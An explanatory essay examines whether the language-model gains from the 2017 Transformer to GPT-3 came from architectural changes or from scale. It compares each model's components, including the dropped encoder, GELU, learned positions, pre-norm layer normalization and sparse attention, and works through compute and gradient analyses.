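# Architecture or scale: what drove progress from the 2017 Transformer to GPT-3

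## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Almost all large ones use the Transformer, a neural network design that a group at Google published in June 2017 as a system for translation. By May 2020 OpenAI had built GPT-3, a general text predictor roughly 800 times as large as the 2017 system. Language models improved enormously in those three years, and a common explanation is that developers barely changed the network's design but made it larger, gave it more text and used more computation to train it.

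Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, stated the part of the claim about the network in a lecture at Stanford. The university lists the lecture for January 10 as the first class of its 2023 seminar on Transformers, and Stanford (2024) counted more than 500,000 views of the recording. According to a transcript of the lecture, Stanford's *Introduction to Transformers w/ Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said that many papers had tried to adjust details of the design, but almost none of the changes had lasted. The one exception was the position of layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers flowing through the network. It used to come after each main operation and now comes before, an arrangement known as pre-norm. Otherwise, Karpathy said, the GPT models and everything else then in use were "basically the 2017 architecture from five years ago". He added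 that newer models often use different positional encodings, which represent word order. That qualification mostly concerns models after GPT-3, which predates the rotary encodings he mentioned.

The period covers four models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the original Transformer, which translated English sentences into German and French. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GPT-1, which kept only the half of the network that writes the output. It was trained to continue text from some 7,000 unpublished books, then tuned for individual tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on text from millions of web pages, and attempted such tasks without any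 tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could often perform a task when given a few examples in its input.

OpenAI's papers describe the lineage much as Karpathy did. GPT-1 "largely follows the original transformer work", GPT-2 follows GPT-1 with a few modifications, and GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 apart from a sparser pattern of attention in some layers. Brown and colleagues also described their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the dataset and the length of training. These descriptions tell us what OpenAI did, but they don't establish which changes made the difference.

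### Two claims in one

The common account claims that the network's architecture changed little and that scale produced most of the gains. Either claim could be true without the other. If the architecture changed little but most of the improvement came from better-chosen text, only the first claim would be true. Scale could also have produced most of the gains even if engineers had rebuilt half the network, provided the rebuilding brought almost no benefit.

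Both claims also leave open how to measure "little" and "gains." "Little" could refer to the number of components that changed or to the effect of changing them. Moving layer normalization, for example, takes a few edited lines of code, however much it affects training. "Gains" is harder to measure because Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality, while Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, most of them unrelated to translation, so no single score covers the whole period. The ideal test would be to train the 2017 design on GPT-3's text, at GPT-3's size, and measure how much worse it performed. The experiments in the literature are much smaller approximations of that test.

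The phrase "depended on" is also ambiguous. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes two questions, whether past improvements owed more to compute or to algorithms, and whether algorithmic progress would itself have looked slower without the build-up of computing power. One can answer "algorithms" to the first and "yes" to the second.

### Prediction, loss and perplexity

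A GPT model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 of them. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

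Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Suppose a model reads a four-token text and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, 1.15, is the loss. The perplexity is e to the power 1.15, or about 3.2. A model that spread its probability evenly over about 3.2 tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have the same loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but real text is never fully predictable.

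Perplexities can be compared only when the text and the unit of prediction are the same. The larger 2017 Transformer reached 4.33 predicting German sentences given the English originals, GPT-1 reached 18.4 continuing novels, and GPT-3 reached 20.5 on Penn Treebank, an old collection of annotated English used as a standard test. Because of these differences, the higher figures don't show that the later models were worse.

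A developer doesn't always want a lower loss. Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing, a training method that rewards the model for leaving a little probability on wrong answers. It made their base model worse at prediction, raising its perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, but improved its translations from 25.3 to 25.8 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

### Inside a Transformer block

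A Transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 512 numbers in the base model of 2017 and 12,288 in GPT-3. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different parameters. A GPT block has two sub-layers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, and the second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. In the lecture, Karpathy called these the communication phase and the computation phase.

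Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query (roughly, what this token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (what it passes on). Stacking these for all tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The term dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token then receives the weighted sum of the values.

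For example, let dₖ be 64, as in the 2017 base model, and suppose a token's query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token therefore takes most of its information from the first of the three and some from the others. Without the division, the first weight would be above 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights leave almost no gradient, the signal used to adjust the parameters in training, so they added the scaling factor.

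Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, as "heads" with their own matrices, then joins the outputs and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. In a GPT model, a mask also sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the model cannot use the token it has to predict. The model can therefore train on about a thousand predictions in one parallel pass over a text of 1,024 tokens. The recurrent networks that dominated before 2017 had to process the same text one token at a time.

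The feed-forward network multiplies a token's vector by a matrix that makes it four times longer, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Later models altered the middle step but kept the fourfold expansion, which Karpathy singled out as one of the 2017 settings that lasted.

Two more ingredients hold the stack together. A residual connection adds a sub-layer's input to its output, so that signals and gradients can bypass the sub-layer. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. The 2017 paper and GPT-2 combine them differently:

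- Post-norm (2017): output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))
- Pre-norm (GPT-2 and GPT-3): output = x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

This is the entire change that Karpathy named. The pre-norm version adds x without normalizing it, while the post-norm version normalizes the whole sum at every step.

Attention on its own does not account for the order of tokens, so the network also needs positional encodings. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. They also tried learned vectors and found nearly identical results.

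### Parameters, tokens and compute

The parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and for a GPT model they can be counted from the description above. With vectors of length d, each block has four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices for the feed-forward network, or 12d² parameters. The total number of parameters, N, is about 12d² times the number of blocks. GPT-3 has 96 blocks and d = 12,288, which gives 174 billion, close to the official 175 billion. Increasing d and the number of blocks can make the model a thousand times larger without changing the operations in a block, which is why it makes sense to discuss scale separately from architecture.

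Training tokens (D) are the tokens a model processes in training, counting repeats, so D can be larger or smaller than the text collection. GPT-1 made 100 passes through its collection of books. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 500 billion, covering Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the largest source, a filtered scrape of the web.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb that most later work uses:

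C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Producing a prediction takes 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with each other in attention, but these would add only one to two percent for GPT-3, given its wide vectors and its context of 2,048 tokens.

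### Where to file a change

The changes between 2017 and 2020 fall into at least five categories, of which architecture and scale are only two.

| Category | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The operations in the network, their order and connections | GPT-2 moved layer normalization |
| Training recipe | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, initialization | GPT-2 started deep networks from smaller weights |
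| Training task | What the model has to predict | GPT-1 predicted the next token instead of a translation |
| Data quality | Which text the model sees, and how often | GPT-2's makers filtered web pages by Reddit votes |
| Scale | Parameters, training tokens and the resulting compute | GPT-3 had over 100 times GPT-2's parameters |

Studies of the subject rarely separate all five. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use "algorithm" for both architecture and training recipe. They also include the choice of how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which another author might well call scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", which covers algorithms and data, and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because much of it may come from better data.

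The answer depends most on how we classify the training text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted more varied text than books or news alone, but found that raw web scrapes contained a lot of junk. They therefore collected about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping a link only if it had at least 3 "karma", a net count of approving votes. This gave GPT-2 both more data and better data, but an author who divides progress only into "architecture" and "scale" will count both improvements as scale.

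A later experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, better model recipes raised scores as much as a 3.7-fold increase in compute, and better text as much as a 12-fold increase. Updating both was equivalent to a 1.57-fold increase in compute each year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

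In the same training runs, algorithms improved 3.7-fold if data is a separate category and about 15-fold if it counts as part of the algorithm. The separate gains do not simply multiply, since 3.7 × 12 = 44, well above 15. These figures shouldn't be applied to 2017–2020, because the experiment covers later years and very small models, for which careful text selection probably matters more than for large ones. But deciding whether an improvement counts as data or algorithm is just as much a problem for that period. Finer categories help only up to a point, because a training recipe can depend on the text it was built around. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes this point about recent improvements in the later stages of training, which it describes as heavily entangled with data.

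### Compute-equivalent gain

Patel and Han's multiples use the standard measure for comparing different kinds of improvement on one scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named it compute-equivalent gain and set out how to calculate it. Researchers train one model without the improvement and one with it, using the same compute C for each, and record both models' performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′ / C. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for techniques applied after the main training run, but it works just as well for a change to the network.

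Kaplan and colleagues found that, when compute budgets are well allocated, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Suppose a network reaches a loss of 3.00, and a modification lowers this to 2.90 at the same compute. The unmodified network would need (3.00 / 2.90)²⁰ ≈ 2 times the compute to reach 2.90, so the modification has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. A loss reduction of about 3 percent is therefore equivalent to roughly doubling the compute. The conversion also magnifies measurement errors. If the second loss were 2.91 instead of 2.90, the gain would be 1.84.

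Forecasters define effective compute as the actual compute multiplied by the gain. With a gain of 2, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP performs like a run of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP using the older methods.

This accounting is simple only if the gain is a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, because an improvement may be worth more in large runs than in small ones. Imagine a new architecture with a gain of 5 at a small budget and 50 at a budget a thousand times larger. A developer who adopts it and also scales up a thousandfold gets 50,000 times the effective compute of the old network at the small budget. The architecture alone would have given a factor of 5 and scaling alone a factor of 1,000, which multiply to 5,000. The remaining factor of 10 appears only when the developer makes both changes, so arithmetic can't assign it to either one.

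## What changed in the network between the 2017 Transformer and GPT-3?

The papers describe the four models in enough detail to compare them part by part, and the table does this for the largest version of each. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers mostly list changes from the previous model, so when an entry repeats the one to its left, the evidence is often OpenAI's statement that it kept the rest of the design. "Dense" attention means that each token can attend to every token the mask allows.

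| Component | Transformer (2017) | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only | Decoder only | Decoder only |
| Blocks | 6 + 6 | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Vector length (d) | 1,024 | 768 | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Attention operation | Scaled dot-product, several heads | Same | Same | Same |
| Attention pattern | Dense | Dense | Dense | Dense and banded layers alternate |
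| Feed-forward expansion | Fourfold | Fourfold | Fourfold | Fourfold |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU | GELU | GELU |
| Position encodings | Sines and cosines | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Residual connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalization | After each sub-layer | After each sub-layer | Before each sub-layer, plus one at the end | Same as GPT-2 |
| Context | One sentence pair | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
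| Vocabulary | About 37,000 (English–German) | About 40,000 | 50,257 | 50,257 |

The core of the block is the same in every column: scaled dot-product attention split over several heads, a feed-forward network that widens each vector fourfold, and a residual connection around each. GPT-1 also kept smaller details of the 2017 model, such as using one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the possible next tokens.

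Some of these settings seem to be conventions rather than choices shown to be best. When Vaswani and colleagues doubled the inner width of the base model's feed-forward network, from four times the vector length to eight, the model's BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 26.2. But the change also increased the parameter count from 65 million to 90 million, so the test doesn't show which ratio is better for a given number of parameters.

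### Dropping the encoder

The 2017 system has two stacks of blocks because translation has an input and an output. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each token can attend to all the others, earlier or later. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, and its self-attention covers only the tokens already generated. Every decoder block also has a third sub-layer, cross-attention, which gives it access to the source. Cross-attention uses the ordinary attention formula but takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

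*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper co-written by two of the Transformer's inventors, introduced the design without an encoder. Liu and colleagues wanted a model to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from source documents. They removed the encoder and joined the sources and the article into one long sequence, with a special token to mark the boundary. The remaining stack learned to predict each token in this sequence from the tokens before it. Cross-attention was no longer needed, since tokens in the article could attend to the sources through ordinary self-attention.

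Liu and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a decoder alone to work. When the input and output are in the same language, an encoder and a decoder probably both have to learn much of the same information about it. The single stack also trains on predicting the input tokens, not just the output. Their main practical concern was input length. Their encoder-decoder failed to learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, where the hardware ran out of memory.

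An encoder block has 12d² parameters. A 2017 decoder block has 16d², because cross-attention needs four more d × d matrices. Removing the encoder and the cross-attention therefore cuts 16 of every 28 parameters in the blocks, or 57 percent, if the width d and the number of layers per stack stay the same. The token vectors remain, which is why Liu and colleagues put the total reduction at almost half.

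For GPT-1, Radford and colleagues adopted this decoder, citing Liu and colleagues. But they used 12 blocks, as many as the 2017 encoder and decoder together, so they did not keep the saving.

A decoder-only model can't use later tokens when it computes the vector for an earlier one. In the sentence "The bank beside the river flooded", a 2017 encoder can use "river" when it computes the vector for "bank". In a decoder-only model, only tokens from "river" onward can combine information from both words. This restriction allows the model to train by predicting every token of any text, which suited OpenAI's new training task.

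### New activations and positions in GPT-1

OpenAI made two smaller substitutions in the same model. One replaced the function in the middle of the feed-forward network. The 2017 version, which sets negative numbers to zero, is known as ReLU. GPT-1 uses the GELU, or Gaussian error linear unit, which comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*:

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x)

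Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is no greater than x. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived the formula by imagining a network that randomly keeps a number or replaces it with zero, and is more likely to keep larger numbers. If it keeps x with probability Φ(x), the average result is xΦ(x). The GELU turns 2 into 1.95 and −0.5 into −0.15, where ReLU would give 2 and 0. Far from zero the two functions are almost equal, so the GELU is in effect a ReLU with a smooth bend in place of the corner.

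The measured benefits of the GELU were small. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained networks to label the parts of speech in tweets, and the median error over five runs was 12.57 percent with the GELU and 12.67 percent with ReLU. On a speech recognition task, the errors were 29.3 and 29.5 percent. The gap was wider on an image test with 100 categories, at 20.74 and 21.77 percent. None of these networks was a Transformer, so the results give only a rough idea of the GELU's effect on GPT-1. The function is also a year older than the Transformer, so Vaswani and colleagues could have used it too.

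The other substitution concerned word order. The fixed pattern that Vaswani and colleagues used is, for position pos and for each pair of vector entries i:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))
PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

The first entries of the position vector oscillate quickly as the position increases, and later entries more slowly, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to more than 60,000. The vector for a position k places later is a linear function of the vector for the current position. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for the network to learn relations such as "three words back", and that the formula might extend to sentences longer than any in training.

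GPT-1 instead has a table with one learned vector for each of its 512 positions. This is simpler, but the table has no entry for position 513, so the model's context length is fixed. A direct test of this change in the 2017 base model found almost no effect on quality. With learned vectors, perplexity stayed at 4.92 and BLEU went from 25.8 to 25.7. The test used translation, where sentences are short, so it provides little evidence about long documents.

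### GPT-2 and the position of layer normalization

The GPT-2 paper describes the network in one paragraph. Radford and colleagues moved layer normalization to the input of each sub-layer, added another after the last block, and scaled down the initial weights of the residual layers according to the network's depth. They also enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the context to 1,024 tokens.

Moving the other normalizations made the extra one necessary. Pre-norm leaves the residual path unnormalized, so the vectors' size accumulates through the stack, and they have to be rescaled before the model scores the next token. A layer normalization has 2d parameters, a scale and a shift for each of the vector's d entries. The extra one therefore accounts for 3,200 of GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, and moving the others added none.

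The remaining changes are not architectural in the strict sense. How the starting weights are set is part of the training recipe. A larger vocabulary introduces no new operation and only adds rows to the embedding matrix, which holds about 5 percent of GPT-2's parameters. A longer context likewise only lengthens the table of positions.

OpenAI treated GPT-2's network as essentially the same as GPT's. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI called the model "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data. Radford and colleagues also trained three smaller versions and described the smallest, with 117 million parameters, as equivalent to the original GPT. It was equivalent in size, but by their account it had the new normalization, vocabulary and context length.

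### Sparse attention in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design for GPT-3, except that they alternated dense attention layers with "locally banded" ones. In a dense layer, the model computes a score between each token and every earlier token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores. A token in a locally banded layer attends only to a band of recent tokens.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes GPT-3's sparse attention pattern as similar to one that OpenAI researchers had published a year earlier. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) wanted to model sequences of tens of thousands of steps, including images and raw audio, for which dense attention required too much computation. They replaced it with two sparser patterns that together still connect every position to every earlier one. In their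 "strided" version, one pattern covers the most recent l positions and the other covers every l-th position before that, with l close to the square root of the sequence length. With l = 128, the last token in a sequence of 12,288 attends to about 225 positions instead of 12,288. Information from any other position reaches that token in two steps, through a position it attends to.

This works well when the data has a regular period, as the rows of an image do. In text, a position 128 tokens back has no special relevance, so Child and colleagues used a "fixed" pattern that divides the sequence into blocks. A token attends to its own block and to the last few positions of every earlier block, which the network learns to use as summaries.

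They compared the patterns on a 100-million-byte extract from Wikipedia, with a context of 12,288 bytes. The loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Attention pattern | Loss on Wikipedia text | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Strided | 1.13 | 0.35 |

The network with the fixed pattern ran more than twice as fast as the one with dense attention and predicted slightly better. Child and colleagues were unsure why it predicted better, but suggested that the pattern might suit the data or that dense attention might be harder to train.

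GPT-3's version is milder than either of theirs because half of its layers remain dense, and in each of those a token can attend directly to the entire context. One of Liu and colleagues' models had already alternated layers that attend within blocks of 256 tokens with layers that attend to the whole sequence in compressed form, in which a learned filter merges every three keys into one and every three values into one.

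### How much could the sparse layers save?

The saving for GPT-3 is tiny, because at its size almost all the work lies elsewhere. For one token in one block, the weights require 12d² multiplications and about as many additions, or 24d² operations. Attention adds operations that involve no weights. The token compares its query with the key of each position it can attend to, which takes 2d operations per position across all heads, and then forms a weighted sum of the values, which takes another 2d. With a context of n tokens, a token has on average about n/2 positions to attend to. The total is 4d × n/2 = 2nd operations, and the ratio to the work in the weights is:

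2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

Longer contexts raise the ratio and wider vectors lower it.

| Model | Context (n) | Vector length (d) | Attention scores relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 512 | 768 | 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 1,600 | 5.3% |
| GPT-3, smallest version (125 million parameters) | 2,048 | 768 | 22% |
| GPT-3, full size | 2,048 | 12,288 | 1.4% |
| Child and colleagues' Wikipedia model | 12,288 | 512 | 200% |

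Only half of GPT-3's layers use sparse attention. Even if attention in those layers required no arithmetic, the saving would equal 0.7 percent of the arithmetic done with the weights. The same pattern could save up to 11 percent in the smallest version of GPT-3. Child and colleagues' model used twice as much arithmetic for attention scores as for weights, so the pattern determined whether their experiment was practical.

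The formula assumes that the program skips the scores for later tokens, as the code of Child and colleagues did. A program that computes them and then masks them out does twice the work, which would raise GPT-3's figure to 2.8 percent and the maximum saving to 1.4 percent. The formula also ignores the softmax, the normalizations and the final scoring of the vocabulary. Scoring the vocabulary adds very little work in the full-size GPT-3, but in the smallest version it adds nearly half as much work as the blocks' weights do, and including it would lower the 22 percent to about 15. Training also involves a backward pass, but this takes about twice as much computation as the prediction on both sides of the ratio, so the ratio stays the same.

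A more serious limitation is that the formula counts operations, not time. In the Wikipedia experiment, attention scores should have made up two-thirds of the arithmetic, yet the strided pattern cut the time per step by 73 percent. Either attention ran less efficiently than the large matrix multiplications, or the dense version also computed the masked scores. But even if each attention operation in GPT-3 took five times as long as an operation in the weights, the sparse layers would have saved less than 4 percent of the training time.

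If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, then using the 0.7 percent from the basic estimate for more training would lower a loss of 3.000 to 2.999.

Apart from any reduction in computation, sparse attention could have changed how well GPT-3 predicts text, and we can't determine that by arithmetic. Among the patterns that Child and colleagues tested on text, one reduced the loss by 1 percent and another, the strided pattern, raised it by 13 percent. But the network with the strided pattern had no layers with dense attention. GPT-3 has a dense layer next to every banded one, so a penalty of that size seems unlikely, as does a large benefit.

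### Is half a network a small change?

Someone could dispute the common view that the network hardly changed, because OpenAI removed half of the 2017 network and then most of the connections in half of the attention layers.

The argument about attention isn't convincing. "Half the attention pattern" refers to operations that make up only about one percent of GPT-3's computation, and the dense layers still connect every token to every earlier one.

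The objection is largely right about the encoder. Removing it eliminated more than half of the parameters in the blocks at a given width and depth, two of the three uses of attention in the 2017 design, and the ability to read the input in both directions. Karpathy's phrase "basically the 2017 architecture" is accurate for the block, but as a description of the whole network it leaves out the biggest structural difference between the 2017 Transformer and GPT-3, which is much bigger than the one exception he named.

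Even so, the change only removed parts of the existing design. Liu and colleagues built their model from the existing decoder, in the same software library, leaving the 2017 decoder block without cross-attention. The missing encoder may be better understood as a consequence of the new training task, since a model that only continues text has no separate input to encode. A large structural change also need not have a large effect on performance, and only direct comparisons of the two layouts can measure that effect.

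OpenAI had dropped the encoder and replaced the activation function and the position encodings by 2018, before its models began to grow. GPT-1, at about 117 million parameters, was smaller than the larger 2017 Transformer, which had 213 million. OpenAI's models then grew by a factor of about 1,500, to 175 billion parameters in GPT-3. Over that stretch, the only changes to the network's operations and connections were the rearranged normalization and the banded attention layers. The network therefore barely changed from GPT-1 to GPT-3, though it had changed more in the year before GPT-1.

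## Why did layer normalization move, and how much did the move matter?

Moving layer normalization added no parameters and almost no arithmetic, so any benefit had to come through training. The new placement may have helped the network predict text better than the old one at the same size, which would be an architectural gain in its own right. Or it may have let engineers train networks that would otherwise have failed, in which case its value depended on whether anyone wanted to build those networks.

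### How gradients travel back through the layers

After each prediction in training, the program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in the last sub-layer, then the one below it, and so on to the bottom, multiplying by one derivative at each step. If most of these derivatives are below 1, the gradient becomes too small for the lower layers to learn from, and if most are above 1, it grows far too large.

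Write xₖ for the vector that enters sub-layer k, F for the attention or feed-forward operation and LN for layer normalization. The two arrangements are:

- Post-norm: xₖ₊₁ = LN(xₖ + F(xₖ))
- Pre-norm: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F(LN(xₖ))

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation*, worked out what each one does to the gradient. Let nₖ be the derivative of the normalization in sub-layer k, and fₖ the derivative of F. These are really matrices, but the argument is the same for ordinary numbers. In post-norm, going back through one sub-layer multiplies the gradient by nₖ(1 + fₖ). Going back through K of them gives:

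gradient at the bottom = gradient at the top × n₁(1 + f₁) × n₂(1 + f₂) × … × n_K(1 + f_K)

The 1 in each bracket comes from the residual connection, which is supposed to let the gradient bypass the sub-layer. But the normalization comes after the addition, so the gradient has to pass through every nₖ even when it bypasses the sub-layers.

In pre-norm, each sub-layer only adds something to the vector, so the final vector is the first one plus a sum:

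x_K₊₁ = x₁ + F(LN(x₁)) + F(LN(x₂)) + … + F(LN(x_K))

Let sₖ be the derivative of the k-th term of that sum with respect to x₁. Then:

gradient at the bottom = gradient at the top × (1 + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

One term is now just 1, with no normalization multiplying it. This term corresponds to the identity path, and along this path the gradient travels from top to bottom unchanged, regardless of how many sub-layers are in between.

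Suppose the entries of x have a variance of 1 and each sub-layer adds an independent output with the same variance. The sum then has a variance of 2. Post-norm divides the sum by √2 to bring the variance back to 1, which also multiplies the gradient on the shortcut by 1/√2, or about 0.71. A block has two sub-layers, so each block halves that gradient.

| Blocks | Sub-layers | Gradient left on the post-norm shortcut | Gradient left on the pre-norm shortcut |
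|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one stack in 2017) | 12 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 12 (GPT-1) | 24 | 0.00024 | 1 |
| 48 (GPT-2) | 96 | 0.0000000000000036 | 1 |

The table exaggerates the problem because some of the gradient flows back through F as well as through the shortcut, and this can make up for what the normalization removes. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under standard assumptions about the starting weights, gradients in a post-norm encoder do not vanish. It found vanishing gradients only in the decoder, mostly at the cross-attention sub-layers. When the researchers combined a post-norm encoder with a pre-norm decoder, the gradients no longer vanished, but an 18-layer model still failed to train.

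GPT models have no cross-attention, so by that analysis a post-norm GPT should behave more like an encoder, and its gradients should not vanish at the start of training. Wang and colleagues did see gradients close to zero in the lowest layers of a deep post-norm encoder, but that training run was failing, so the vanishing could have been a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. The two designs do differ in the identity path, but that probably isn't the whole reason pre-norm trains more easily.

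### Why post-norm needs a slow start

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Vaswani and colleagues did not start the 2017 Transformer at its full learning rate. They used warm-up, which raises the rate in a straight line over the first T steps:

learning rate at step t = maximum rate × t / T

With T = 4,000, as in the 2017 paper, the first step is 4,000 times smaller than the largest one.

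In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained post-norm Transformers with and without learning-rate warm-up. The models had 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers and learned to translate German into English from about 153,000 sentence pairs. They scored about 34 BLEU with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A shorter warm-up of 500 steps gave 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate, so developers had to tune the length of the warm-up as well as include it.

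Their explanation concerns the layers near the output. For a network with L blocks and vectors of length d, they proved upper bounds on the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix at the start of training:

- Post-norm: at most of order d√(ln d)
- Pre-norm: at most of order d√(ln d / L)

Only the pre-norm bound falls as the network gets deeper. At 48 blocks it is smaller by a factor of √48, or about 7, because the derivative of layer normalization is inversely proportional to the length of its input vector. In post-norm, every normalization resets the vector's length, so the last one receives a vector of the same typical length at any depth. In pre-norm, the vector keeps growing, and after l blocks its squared length is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. After 48 blocks, that is between 25d and 73d. The final normalization therefore shrinks both the vector and the gradient.

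The proof assumes a simplified network in which every token attends equally to all the others, and it gives only an upper bound, which can't show that a gradient is large. But measurements agreed with it. When Xiong and colleagues increased the depth from 6 to 14 layers per stack, the gradient in the last layer stayed at about 1.6 with post-norm and shrank with pre-norm. They concluded that large early steps on these gradients make post-norm training unstable, and that warm-up keeps the steps small until the gradients have settled.

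Large gradients can't completely explain the problem with Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a large gradient does not necessarily cause a large step. Liu and colleagues confirmed that Adam's steps were of similar size across layers even where the gradients were not. Xiong and colleagues could reply that warm-up also helped with plain gradient descent, which has no such correction, but that doesn't resolve the problem for Adam.

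Liu and colleagues proposed a different cause, which they called amplification. They estimated that when every parameter changes a little, the network's output moves in proportion to the sum of its sub-layers' shares of variance. A sub-layer's share is the fraction of the residual path's variance that comes from its output, measured just after that output is added. In post-norm this share is constant, and it equals one half if each output has the same variance as the vector it is added to. In pre-norm the variance of the residual path grows with depth, so the i-th sub-layer's share is 1/i.

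| Sub-layers | Post-norm sum | Pre-norm sum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 96 | 48 | 5.1 |

An eightfold increase in depth therefore makes a post-norm network eight times as sensitive to small changes, but a pre-norm network only about 1.7 times as sensitive. The predicted pattern fitted random parameter changes with an R² of 0.99. The fit was looser for Adam's actual updates, at 0.75, though the post-norm output still changed far more than the pre-norm output. Smaller updates also help, but not always enough, since an 18-layer post-norm model still failed when Liu and colleagues extended its warm-up from 8,000 steps to 32,000.

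### When pre-norm arrived

Pre-norm predates GPT-2. Radford and colleagues compared pre-norm to a "pre-activation residual network", an image recognition design from 2016 that also kept the shortcut free of other operations. Wang and colleagues traced the use of pre-norm in Transformers to several translation toolkits, the earliest from 2017. One was Tensor2Tensor, the library that held the official Transformer code.

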